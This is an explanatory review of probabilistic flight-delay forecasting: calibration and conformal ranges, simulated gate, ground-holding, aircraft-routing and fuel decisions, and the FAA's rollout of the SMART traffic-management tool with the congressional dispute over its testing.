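| 5% quantile to median | 45% | 49% | 47% | 52% |
| Median to 95% quantile | 45% | 38% | 41% | 37% |

These probabilities are far more trustworthy than the spread of the KLM forest, and the test was harder because all the test flights came after the training flights. The share of turnarounds that fell within the forecast range was within three percentage points of its target, but the median forecast was too high. Between 52% and 63% of turnarounds were shorter than the median forecast made when the aircraft reached the gate, whereas half should have been. The range is also about 45 minutes wide on average, so even a controller who trusts it may learn little about a particular flight.

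Calibration results are harder to find for yes-or-no forecasts of whether a flight will be late. OwnYourAI's *Calibrated and Explainable Flight Delay Prediction with Tree-Based Models in Machine Learning*, a commercial summary of research on Boston Logan Airport, reports an AUC of 0.939 and a Brier score of 0.087 after calibration. How much this improves on always forecasting the average rate depends on the share of flights that were late, which the summary does not give. If 20% were late, the average rate would score 0.16 and the model would be 46% better. If half were late, it would score 0.25 and the model would be 65% better. The summary also has no reliability diagram, and because the Brier score also rewards a model for separating late flights from punctual ones, 0.087 does not prove good calibration.

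### Recalibration

If the points on the calibration plot lie off the diagonal, the analyst can adjust the probabilities using flights the model was not trained on. The two standard methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. With $q$ as the stated probability and $p$ as the corrected one, a common form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

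Changing $a$ moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing $b$ makes them more or less extreme. Thinning shifts every forecast by the same amount on this scale, so setting $b = 1$ and $a = \ln k$ undoes it exactly.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher stated probability should never mean a lower true one. Suppose flights with stated chances of delay of 10%, 20% and 30% were late 8%, 25% and 19% of the time, with 100 flights in each group. The last two results are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their average, 22%. It can correct faults of any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because it can fit chance variations as if they were real.

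Boosted trees, the most common type of delay model, sometimes need recalibration. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and that both methods corrected them very well. After correction, boosted trees had the lowest average squared error of all the model types compared. Newer boosting programs usually train on a score that rewards correct probabilities, so an analyst should check the diagram before assuming that they have the same problem.

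With either method, the stated and observed rates should roughly agree on average if there are enough future flights and they resemble those in the calibration data. Neither method guarantees anything about a particular flight.

### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee, though for ranges instead of single probabilities. An airline sets aside, say, 999 past flights not used to train the model and records how far off each forecast was. It then finds the 900th smallest error, perhaps 21 minutes. The range for each new flight runs from 21 minutes below its forecast to 21 minutes above.

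The new flight's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. In general, with $N$ flights set aside and a tolerated miss rate $\varepsilon$, the airline uses the error with rank $(N+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. As *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) explains, the method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It requires the flights to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

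The guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate model, but the ranges will be very wide. The method can also correct quantile forecasts like those at Swiss, by adding the same number of minutes at each end of every range. But the guarantee applies only to the average over all flights, a property that *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) calls marginal coverage. An airline could have 90% coverage overall, but only 52% on the worst 5% of days and 92% on the rest.

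Exchangeability is also doubtful for flights, because delays come in clusters and conditions change. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses a version of conformal prediction that does not assume it. The forecaster adjusts the range slightly after each outcome. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of half a minute, each outcome outside the range widens later ranges by 0.45 minutes at each end, and each outcome inside it narrows them by 0.05 minutes at each end. These adjustments cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

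The paper proves that the long-run miss rate approaches its target whatever the weather, even if outcomes arrive late. After $T$ forecasts, the gap between the two is at most $(b + \tau\eta)/(\eta T)$, where $b$ is the span of possible outcomes, $\eta$ is the step and $\tau$ is the number of forecasts issued before an outcome arrives. If delays span 400 minutes, the step is half a minute and outcomes arrive 100 flights late, the gap is guaranteed to be below one percentage point only after 90,000 flights. A larger step reduces the number of flights needed but makes the ranges fluctuate more. The long-run rate can also be right even if most of the misses fall on a few very bad days.

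### Storm days

Suppose that flights with a stated 20% risk are late 15% of the time on nine days out of ten and 65% of the time on the tenth, which is stormy. The average is 20%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. But an airline whose break-even risk is 25% will take no action on any of these flights, and on each stormy day it will lose an avoidable 3,200 euros per flight.

In Derie's results, errors were smallest in the orderly weeks of early April and largest around Easter and during a later surge in air traffic restrictions. Coverage was 87% over the whole test, so it could have been much lower in some weeks. Derie concludes that the inputs do not fully capture what happens on disrupted days.

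The natural remedy is to calibrate separately for different conditions. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes a method that divides the data into regions and fits a separate Platt curve in each, but only where this works better than a single curve. An airline can do the same with conformal prediction by setting aside one group of flights for days with a storm forecast and another for the rest. It has to define the groups by information available when it issues the forecast, because it doesn't yet know which days will turn out stormy.

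The number of bad days limits how well forecasts for them can be calibrated separately. Ten storms might affect 3,000 flights, but they provide only ten examples of storms, and the eleventh may be different. *Conformal calibrators* (2019), which applies the conformal idea to whole distributions, left performance within subgroups and on time series for further research.

### Tests that share a day with the training data

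A random split makes accuracy tests easier and also makes calibration look better than it is, because the model is tested on days that were partly included in its training data. In the KLM data, one of the most influential inputs was the day's total number of passengers in the airline's membership programme. That figure is the same for every flight that day and nearly unique to the day, so a model could use it to identify the date and learn that flights were badly delayed on the day with 35,214 members.

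Beltman and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole days to either training or testing. But they chose the days at random, so a test day in June 2022 could still fall between training days. Such a split shows how well the model predicts delays on unseen days within the period it was trained on. Testing how well it predicts future delays requires a split by date, like Derie's.

The inputs used in training can also include information that isn't available when a forecast is made. Beltman and colleagues trained their model on the actual arrival times of inbound aircraft. For 58% of flights, the inbound aircraft had not arrived 90 minutes before departure, so in use the model has to rely on an estimate. Derie found a similar problem when an airline swaps aircraft. The historical data already contained the final pairing of inbound and outbound flights, but the live system received that update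 only later. In both cases, forecast ranges that look right on past data will tend to be too narrow in use.

### When conditions change

A calibration result applies to the period in which it was measured. In *Scalable Arrival Flight Delay Prediction*, Momtaz, Idrissi and colleagues tested three types of tree model on US data for each year from 2015 to 2023, training only on earlier years. The models explained much less of the variation in delays in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic, and their errors rose in 2023. The dataset has 171,666 records, about a quarter of US flights in a single month, so the records are probably summaries or a small sample. The study is therefore better evidence that models trained on past data can become less accurate than of how much accuracy they lose on individual flights.

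Researchers disagree about whether to train on data from abnormal years. Dolman and colleagues left the pandemic out. Beltman and colleagues kept it, along with the staffing and logistics problems that followed, because removing the pandemic flights left less data and made the forecasts worse. Most of those problems were over by November 2022, almost a year before the trial runs. Training on an unusually bad period, as well as the thinning, might therefore explain the excessive forecasts, but fifteen flights are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

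If a staff shortage raises the share of late flights from 20% to 35% and affects all flights alike, an analyst can quickly correct the forecasts. The odds of delay have risen from 0.25 to 0.54, so the analyst multiplies every flight's odds by 2.15. A forecast of 60% becomes 76%, and one of 6.7% becomes 13%. In practice, a shortage usually affects some airports and hours more than others, and a uniform correction then leaves forecasts too low for the flights affected most and too high for those affected least.

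Whether recalibration helps also depends on how quickly conditions change. An airline that recalibrates every month can adapt to a summer of staff shortages after a few bad weeks, but a computer outage that grounds its fleet for a day ends before the airline has data to recalibrate on. The best response to an outage is probably to ignore the model until operations recover, and to mark the affected flights in the records so that later training does not treat them as normal.

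### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

All these checks compare forecasts with what happened, so they become misleading when someone acts on a forecast and prevents the delay. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 flights a 60% chance of delay. If the airline protects them all and prevents four fifths of the 60 expected delays, only 12 flights are late. The reliability diagram then shows an observed rate of 12% for a forecast of 60%, which makes the model look far too pessimistic.

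If an analyst "corrects" these forecasts to 12%, they fall below the airline's break-even point, so the airline stops protecting the flights and the delays return. The next retraining raises the forecasts again, and the cycle can start over. The airline cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the forecasts were right and its countermeasure worked, because a bad model and a useless countermeasure could produce the same record if the true risk was 12% all along.

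One of the KLM trial flights shows the mechanism on a small scale. Shortly after the first forecast, air traffic managers gave the flight a slot that added 27 minutes of delay, and the forecast rose accordingly. The dispatcher found a route around the crowded airspace, the slot returned to its earlier time, and the flight left 29 minutes late, almost exactly as first predicted. The higher forecast looks like an error in the records, although it was reasonable until the dispatcher acted. (The dispatcher was responding to the slot, since nobody was using the model's forecasts.)

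This problem mostly does not affect the KLM forecast when it is used as intended, to decide on extra fuel. Extra fuel lets a flight make up time in the air but does not change when it leaves the gate, so the airline can still compare the predicted departure delay with the actual one. Aircraft swaps and reroutes can change the delay that was predicted, which makes the forecasts that prompt them harder to check.

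To check the calibration of forecasts that staff act on, an airline has to record each forecast as issued, what staff did in response and when. It could then test the forecasts on flights where staff did nothing to prevent a delay, but these flights are rarely typical. Staff may have left them alone because they knew of some reason not to worry, or because no spare aircraft was available on a very bad day.

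A more reliable method is to leave a few randomly chosen flights unprotected. This costs least for flights whose risk is just above the break-even point. With the costs used earlier, leaving a flight with a 30% risk unprotected costs an average of 400 euros, compared with 2,800 euros for one with a 60% risk. For about 40,000 euros, the airline could leave a hundred of the 30% flights unprotected, spread over many days, and estimate their true risk to within about nine percentage points. It could also measure how well the countermeasure works by comparing these flights with similar ones that it did protect.

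## Simulated decisions that use delay forecasts

Withholding a countermeasure from some flights is a reliable way to measure what it saves, but few researchers can run that experiment at an airline, so researchers usually simulate the decision. They feed forecasts into a planning model, use it to choose gates, routes or fuel, and calculate what the plan would have cost under real or simulated conditions.

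A forecast can improve a plan in two ways. Its best estimate may be closer to the actual time than the timetable is, or it may show which times are uncertain, so that the planner can leave room where a delay is likely. A researcher could separate the two effects by running the same planning model with the timetable, then with one forecast time per flight, and then with the full forecast distribution. Most of the studies below omit the run with one forecast time per flight.

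### Gates at Rotterdam

In *Probabilistic Flight Delay Predictions Using Machine Learning*, Zoutendijk and Mitici (2021) used delay forecasts to assign aircraft to gates at Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Their basic planning model divides the day into five-minute slots and uses only the timetable. Each aircraft gets one gate for its whole stay, and no gate may have two aircraft scheduled in the same slot.

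The second model replaces the timetable with probabilities. If $F_a(t)$ is the chance that an aircraft has arrived by time $t$ and $F_d(t)$ is the chance that it has left, the chance that it is at the airport is

$$p(t) = F_a(t)\,\bigl(1-F_d(t)\bigr).$$

The formula treats arrival and departure as independent. Since an aircraft cannot leave before it arrives, the exact value is $F_a(t)-F_d(t)$, which is never larger than the formula's result, so the formula is conservative.

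If two aircraft have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of needing the same gate in a given time slot, the chance that both need it is $p_1p_2$, and the planner sets a limit $r$ on this chance. Suppose that at 12:15 one aircraft has a 20% chance of still being at the gate and the next has a 50% chance of having arrived. The chance of overlap is 10%, so they may share the gate if $r$ is 10% or 15%, but not if it is 5%. The planning software can add terms but not multiply them, so the model gives each aircraft a weight of $p^2/(r+p^2)$ and requires the weights at each gate to total at most 1. For two aircraft, this is equivalent to $p_1p_2 \le r$.

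Zoutendijk and Mitici compared the plans with the actual arrival and departure times on 30 days in July and August 2019, when the airport handled about 32 aircraft a day. They counted an aircraft as conflicted if it would have shared its gate with another for at least one slot.

| Plan | Conflicted aircraft per day | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timetable only | 5.03 | |
| Forecasts, limit of 15% | 2.57 | 49% |
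| Forecasts, limit of 10% | 1.73 | 66% |
| Forecasts, limit of 5% | 1.33 | 74% |

The published claim of "up to 74%" is for the strictest limit. Plans could meet that limit because Zoutendijk and Mitici assumed eight gates and the timetable filled only 11% of the available gate time. A 5% limit might be impossible to meet at a busy airport.

The timetable plan was also easy to beat. The model rated all gates equally, so a plan with five minutes between two aircraft scored as well as one with an hour. Because the gates were empty 89% of the time, a planner could probably have avoided many of the conflicts without a forecast by leaving the longest possible gaps between aircraft.

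Better estimates of arrival times can explain little of the improvement. The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 15.0 minutes for arrivals, compared with 15.4 if every flight were assumed to be on time. Better estimates may have helped more for departures, where the forecasts had an error of 12.5 minutes, compared with 17.8. Both comparisons make the forecasts look more accurate than they would be in practice, because they used the measured weather at the other airport instead of a weather forecast. Most of the gain therefore probably came from allowing for uncertainty, but only a run with single forecast times could confirm this.

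The stated uncertainty was too small. As in the KLM study, the distributions came from the spread of a random forest's trees. Their standard deviations averaged 12 minutes for departures and 14 for arrivals, about half the root mean square errors of 23 and 24 minutes. Some pairs of aircraft that met the 5% limit must therefore have had a real risk above 5%. Zoutendijk and Mitici had also trained a neural network whose spread matched its errors much better, but they used the forest to assign gates because its forecasts were slightly more accurate.

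Cao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting flight arrival times with deep learning*, try to reduce gate conflicts by predicting arrival times more accurately instead of planning more cautiously.

### Holding flights on the ground

Ground delay programs involve a similar choice. The simplest planning model, the deterministic ground-holding model, treats each airport's capacity as known and sets departure times to minimise the total cost of waiting on the ground and in the air. Stochastic ground-holding models use several possible capacities, each with a probability. They set ground delays before the actual capacity is known, and include the expected cost of the queues that will form if it is too low.

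In a variant of the earlier example, 60 flights are due in an hour, and cloud may or may not cut capacity from 60 landings to 30. Holding a flight on the ground costs 1 unit and making it circle costs 3. Holding 30 flights therefore costs 30 units for certain, while holding none costs 90 units if the cloud comes. The stochastic model's solution is to hold the 30 flights if the chance of cloud is above one third, which is also the threshold under the cost-loss rule.

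With a forecast of a 25% chance of cloud, it holds no flights. A *distributionally robust* model guards against errors in the forecast by minimising the expected cost under the worst distribution within a set distance of it. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability that must move multiplied by how far it moves. Raising the chance of cloud from 25% to 35% moves 0.10 of the probability by 30 landings, a distance of 3. If the planner allows for an error of that size, holding no flights could cost an average of 31.5 units, so the robust model holds 30 flights.

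Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, tested all three models on 30 major US airports. The researchers forecast airport capacity rather than flight delays. Their neural network takes the weather and the runways in use and gives a probability for each possible number of landings and take-offs in each 15-minute period over the next 12 hours. Since nobody records an airport's true capacity, they estimated it from periods when the airport seemed to be working at its limit.

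They then simulated days on which capacity fell 10% to 50% below the forecast. The table shows the cost of each plan for 26 December 2019, with the cost of the deterministic plan set to 100 in each row.

| Shortfall in capacity | Deterministic | Stochastic | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| 30% | 100 | 63.4 | 56.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 66.9 | 56.5 |

Over six test days, the robust plan cost 40% to 46% less than the deterministic plan. Its cost ranged from 0.1% more to 15.6% less than that of the stochastic plan.

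The 40% figure is a poor guide to real savings, because the deterministic plan used the most optimistic capacity in the forecast. No air traffic manager would assume that capacity when planning for a winter storm. All three plans relied on the same forecast, so none of the gain came from better prediction. Using the whole distribution instead of the best case accounted for nearly all of the saving when the shortfall was 10%, and about three quarters of it on this day when the shortfall was 50%. The rest came from the robust model's protection against a wrong distribution.

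Even the 15.6% is a favourable figure, because Wu and colleagues chose days on which the forecasts had been most over-optimistic and tested only further shortfalls, the situation in which caution helps. They also tried many settings for the size of the error to guard against and reported the best one for each shortfall, whereas a manager would have to choose the setting before knowing how wrong the forecast was. *Distributionally Robust Ground Delay Programs with Learning-Driven Airport Capacity Predictions* (2024), an earlier version of the work, lists finding this setting without an exhaustive search as a task for future research.

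The robust model had a lot to correct because the capacity forecasts were poorly calibrated. Ranges meant to contain the actual capacity 90% of the time did so between 38% and 93% of the time, depending on the airport and on whether the forecast was for arrivals or departures. Recalibrating the ranges might have achieved some of the same saving more simply.

### Which aircraft flies next

An airline can use delay forecasts to decide which aircraft will fly which sequence of flights. Suppose two aircraft are due at the same airport at noon, the next flights leave at 12:45 and 13:30, and each aircraft needs 40 minutes on the ground. If one of the two is likely to be half an hour late, it should take the 13:30 flight so that its late arrival doesn't delay either departure. This assignment gives the schedule's existing spare time to the aircraft that is likely to need it.

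Birolini and Jacquillat (2023), in *Day-ahead aircraft routing with data-driven primary delay predictions*, developed such a method with the Spanish airline Vueling. Past delays are misleading here because they include knock-on delay from the old routes, which would change under new ones. The researchers therefore estimated each flight's primary delay, the part not inherited from an earlier flight, and trained a model to predict only that. Its mean absolute error was 7 to 8 minutes. This is not comparable with the 16 minutes at Geneva, because that model also had to predict knock-on delay.

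In tests on later Vueling data, the new routes cut delay costs by 3% to 5%. The savings came from giving aircraft shorter sequences of flights and placing spare time where it would stop long delays from spreading later in the day. Birolini and Jacquillat tried both deterministic and stochastic planning models. This range covers both, so it does not show how much representing uncertainty added.

In *Managing delay in tail assignment*, a study at Air France, Baty and Parmentier (2026) planned aircraft routes about a week ahead for 129 past cases with 60 to 600 flights each. Allowing for delays raised operating costs by 21% but cut delay costs by 79% and total costs by 62%.

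The two studies used very different baselines. Birolini and Jacquillat compared their routes with real-world ones, while the Air France baseline ignored delays. Baty and Parmentier acknowledge that this baseline's operating costs were unrealistically low, because the airline normally adds time buffers between flights. They left the buffers out because these often make it impossible to cover every flight, and planners then have to fix the plan by hand. A saving of 3% to 5% is therefore a better guide to what an airline might gain, although it is also incomplete because the Vueling models did not count operating costs such as fuel.

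In the Air France study, Baty and Parmentier represented uncertainty about delays with scenarios, each a simulated set of delays for all the flights. Planning with 100 scenarios reduced the total cost by 62%, and planning with only one reduced it by 60%, so nearly all of the gain came from allowing for delays at all rather than from describing their distribution. The planning model received its scenarios ready-made, so the study does not test whether a more accurate forecast would have helped.

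### Fuel for bad weather

Keith and Leyton (2007), in *An experiment to measure the value of statistical probability forecasts for airports*, estimated the monetary value of forecasts of low cloud and poor visibility, which can force a flight to divert. They studied 18 daily American Airlines flights to three US airports over 14 months, or about 7,500 flights. Each daily flight had a break-even probability for carrying extra fuel, based on the airline's own costs.

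The experiment compared two ways of deciding whether to add fuel. In one, the dispatcher followed the official airport forecast, which was in effect a yes or no. In the other, the dispatcher added fuel whenever a statistical forecast based on recent weather observations around the airport put the probability of bad weather at or above the flight's break-even probability.

The conference version, *An Experiment to Measure the Value of Statistical Probability Forecasts for Aerodromes*, reports that the probability forecasts reduced the total cost by 42%, from $1,010,889 to $583,928. Costs fell for all 18 daily flights, with savings ranging from 12% on a 2,500-mile route to 83% on a 550-mile route.

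The published average of $23,000 "per flight" is the saving over 14 months for a flight that operates every day, or about $57 per departure. Keith and Leyton multiplied this average by the 2,000 to 3,000 daily flights of a large airline to estimate a saving of about $50 million a year. This estimate assumes that all the airline's flights resemble these 18, although other destinations may have much better or worse weather.

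Keith and Leyton think the saving probably came from a better balance between false alarms and misses for each flight, not from more accurate forecasts. This fits the earlier point that a yes-or-no forecast applies the same cut-off to users with different costs. In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason concluded that airport forecasts lose considerable economic value when forecasters reduce them to yes or no.

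But the probabilities also came from a different forecasting method, which earlier tests had found more skilful than several alternatives, so better prediction may account for part of the 42%. The researchers could have checked by using a single cut-off to turn the statistical probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts. The saving from replacing the official forecast with these would measure the benefit of better prediction, and any further saving from using the full probabilities would measure the benefit of including uncertainty.

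A dispatcher could not simply have adopted the cheaper method, because the cloud and visibility limits in the study were also the FAA's criteria for adding fuel in case of a diversion. An airline would probably have needed the FAA's permission to leave out that fuel when a statistical model gave a low probability of weather below those limits.

### Training for the decision

In all the studies so far, the forecasting model learned to make accurate forecasts, which a separate planning model then used. *Decision-focused training* instead scores the forecasting model on the cost of the resulting plan.

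Suppose aircraft A will be 20 minutes late and aircraft B 30 minutes late. One must take a flight with 5 spare minutes and the other a flight with 50. Assigning B to the flight with 50 spare minutes leaves a knock-on delay of 15 minutes on A's next flight, compared with 25 minutes on B's next flight if the assignments are swapped.

| Model | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average error | Knock-on delay |
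| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 min | 10 min | 17.5 min | 15 min |
| Second | 26 min | 25 min | 5.5 min | 25 min |

The second model is much more accurate but leads to the worse decision, because it puts the two aircraft in the wrong order. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a training score for problems of this kind. If $c$ stands for the true costs, $\hat{c}$ for the predicted ones and $w^*(\cdot)$ for the cheapest plan given a set of costs, the score is

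$$c^{\top}w^*(\hat{c}) - c^{\top}w^*(c),$$

the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best plan. Here it is 0 for the first model and 10 minutes for the second.

This score is hard to use directly in training. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the plan unchanged, so the score stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the model. When the plan does change, the score jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute. In their tests on route finding and investment, it helped most when the forecasting model was too simple to capture the real pattern. It can improve little on a model that already predicts the expected costs correctly.

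The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) extends the criticism to the Wasserstein distance that robust planners use. In the earlier example with 60 flights, moving 10% of the probability from 60 landings to 30 could change the plan. Moving it from 100 landings to 70 is an equally large error by this measure but would not change it, because the airport could still take all 60 flights.

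There is little evidence from aviation. Lui and Demirel (2025), in *Gradient-based smart predict-then-optimize framework for aircraft arrival scheduling problem*, trained a neural network in this way to schedule landings at London Gatwick, using 47,452 arrivals from the summer of 2024. They report costs up to 85% lower than when aircraft land in the order they arrive, and 43% below the "optimized true cost". No schedule can cost less than the best possible one if both are measured with the same true costs, so the network's cost and the "optimized true cost" were probably calculated on different bases. The 85% figure may have the same problem.

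Baty and Parmentier (2025), in *Combinatorial optimization and decision-focused learning for stochastic tail assignment*, used a related method for Air France's aircraft. They trained a neural network to imitate good plans for small sets of flights, then applied it to larger ones. Total costs changed by less than 1% on the small sets but fell by 25% to 27% on the large ones. They do not identify the comparison plan in their slides. Conventional stochastic planning becomes very slow on large sets, while Baty reports that the trained network needs about as much computing time as planning that ignores delays. The gain may therefore come from finding a good plan quickly rather than from better information about delays.

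### Where simulations are too generous

Simulated users follow every recommendation. Real dispatchers who distrust the model may ignore it. If they do so mostly on stormy days, the airline could lose much of the saving even if they follow the model on most other days. Dispatchers may also have good reasons to overrule the model, such as a maintenance problem missing from the data.

The simulated alternatives also leave no room for adjustment. In the Rotterdam study, an aircraft still at its gate causes a conflict with the next arrival, although a controller would usually send that arrival to an empty gate. The Air France model also does not let the airline change its routes once they are set, although airlines swap aircraft on the day. Because real staff can repair a bad plan, a better plan saves less in practice than in these simulations.

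The assumed costs can change the decision. Wu and colleagues set the cost of waiting in the air at three times the cost of waiting on the ground, the top of the range of 1.2 to 3 that they cite. The US operating costs given earlier imply a ratio of about 1.5 to 2. At a ratio of 1.5, holding the flights in the ground-holding example would be worthwhile only if the chance of cloud exceeded two thirds, compared with one third at a ratio of 3, and the robust plan would then hold none of them.

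In all of these simulations, other airlines do not react. This hardly matters for fuel decisions, because one flight's extra fuel does not delay another, but it matters much more when airlines compete for the same runway. If several airlines saw a forecast of congestion at 18:00 and each moved its flights to 19:00, the congestion would move to 19:00 too.

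## Forecasts in air traffic management

Air traffic managers can plan for all airlines together, which lets them avoid just moving congestion from one hour to the next, but a wrong forecast then affects every airline. Since November 2026, traffic managers across the US have been receiving recommendations from SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI-supported forecasting tool.

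### What SMART forecasts

The FAA bought SMART from Air Space Intelligence, a startup whose software some airlines already use to plan routes. Pope (2026) reported in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* that the FAA awarded the company a 12-year, $875 million contract in June. The money also covers a second system, according to *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), a report by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft flying between airports.

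The FAA's SMART system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace, whereas most of the models described so far forecast the delay of a single flight. It then suggests new routes or departure times before a queue forms. This might help because, according to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the agency often plan with different data and may not discover a conflict until the aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or in the air. The stated goal is "zero delays at the start of the day".

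The other main use is managing airspace around storms. The FAA now closes stormy airspace in large rectangular blocks, according to a government fact sheet described in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Storms are irregular in shape, and aircraft could often fly safely through the gaps. A forecast of how the gaps will move would let managers close less airspace and reopen it sooner.

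Whether a gap in a storm is worth using depends on how likely it is to close. Suppose a route through the gap takes 12 minutes less than flying around the storm if the gap stays open, but 40 minutes more if it closes and the flight has to turn back. With a 5% chance of closing, the route saves 9.4 minutes on average. With a 25% chance, it takes one minute longer on average. The break-even probability is 12/52, or 23%. A manager who receives only the recommended route cannot tell these two cases apart, and the FAA's fact sheet does not mention probabilities.

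### From forecast to local manager

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how scheduling recommendations reach air traffic managers. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where managers decide whether to act.

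Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and SMART does not feed information directly into the systems they use for this. At worst, therefore, a bad recommendation would probably lengthen a flight or overload a sector (the piece of airspace that one team of controllers handles). Managers would have to relieve an overloaded sector, which is still a safety concern because controllers have less time for each aircraft.

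Because of this chain, a good forecast can also go unused. If the specialists, the command centre and the local manager each passed on 80% of the recommendations they received, only 51% would take effect. Each review also takes time, and a flight has fewer alternatives once it has left the gate. To find out where savings are lost, the FAA would need to record refusals at each stage and the reasons for them.

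A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret on its own. Local managers may accept nearly every recommendation because the recommendations are good, or because the managers are too busy to check them. Psychologists call this unchecked acceptance automation bias. It is more likely when people are overworked, and the US has been short of air traffic controllers for more than a decade.

### The 180 reroutes

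When the FAA announced the extension, it reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, or 3.6 a day over the 50 days since the launch. It put the average saving at 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, which adds up to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

The two averages are not quite consistent. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 13 gallons a minute in cruise, so ten fewer minutes in the air should save about 130 gallons. The lower figure could be right if many of the flights used smaller regional jets, or if some of the minutes were saved on the ground.

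The FAA's most striking example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that SMART shortened by 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so either the trial covered more than flights at the three Washington airports or the example came from outside it. In either case, the best of 180 results is weak evidence of the typical one.

The agency has not published a comparison group, so the baseline for the ten minutes saved is unclear. Airlines and traffic managers also reroute flights around storms without SMART, and they might have rerouted some of these 180 anyway.

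If the ten-minute saving was forecast rather than measured, it is probably too high. Suppose every candidate reroute would save 5 minutes, but each forecast is equally likely to be 10 minutes too high or too low. Half of the candidates then appear to save 15 minutes and the other half appear to lose 5. If managers use only the first half, the average forecast saving is 15 minutes, but the actual saving is 5. The same kind of overestimate occurs, to a lesser degree, whenever someone picks the options with the best forecasts.

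A fair test would withhold a random share of the recommendations and compare the two groups of flights. Measuring flying time would give a more precise result than measuring arrival delay, because flying time on a given route varies much less. Suppose the FAA compared 180 rerouted flights with 180 others. If arrival delays varied as widely as at the airport that Lemay and Bastin studied (a standard deviation of 67 minutes), the result would be uncertain by about 14 minutes either way, so a real ten-minute saving could easily go unnoticed. If flying times had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the uncertainty would be only about two minutes.

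Even that test would miss the effects on other flights, because a reroute that relieves one sector adds an aircraft to another. To measure the total effect, the FAA would have to switch the recommendations on and off by day or by region. A 90-day trial would then provide only 90 observations. If the average delay varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, 45 days with SMART and 45 without would show the difference only to within about six minutes per flight. To detect a smaller difference, the FAA would need to adjust for weather and traffic.

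### How many reroutes would pay for it

The contract comes to about $73 million a year if the FAA spends it evenly. The operating cost and the value of passengers' time given earlier can be used to estimate how many ten-minute savings would cover that amount.

| Benefits counted | Value per reroute | Reroutes needed per day | Compared with the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline's operating costs | $1,008 | 198 | 55 times as many |
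| Operating costs and the time of 150 passengers | $2,183 | 92 | 25 times as many |

The larger number is still less than 1% of the roughly 22,400 domestic flights a day in the official US statistics for June 2026. SMART could therefore pay for itself by helping a small minority of flights, if the ten-minute figure is accurate. The estimate could be too high because it assigns the whole cost of the contract to SMART and ignores any savings from better departure times, or too low because it leaves out the cost of the FAA's own specialists.

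The trial's low rate may reflect its limited scale. The national figures should quickly show whether it does, but they have not yet appeared. Emma Hurt reported that Atlanta was among the first cities to see SMART's effects (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). Two weeks after the national launch, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) still gave the figures from the Washington trial.

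### The dispute over testing

In early October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART. They complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They had also heard that some front-line workers learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. The controllers' union said the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or introduction.

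The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had checked their accuracy, and how they perform in severe weather, with missing data or during an outage. They also asked whether anyone records when staff override a recommendation, and which measures would determine whether the trial had succeeded. They understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before extending it, but the national launch came after 50 days.

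A second group, most of the Democrats on the House transport committee, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes their concern that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a fault of models that generate text. A model that predicts traffic volumes is more likely to give badly calibrated forecasts, or to fail in a kind of storm that was rare in its training data. The lawmakers' question about the type of model matters because the two kinds need different tests.

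The FAA has replied that people make the decisions. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised that a human would always manage the airspace and said that SMART only provides better information. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR that the AI does the computation and the human operator is the judge. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the tool as "transformational" in an interview quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*.

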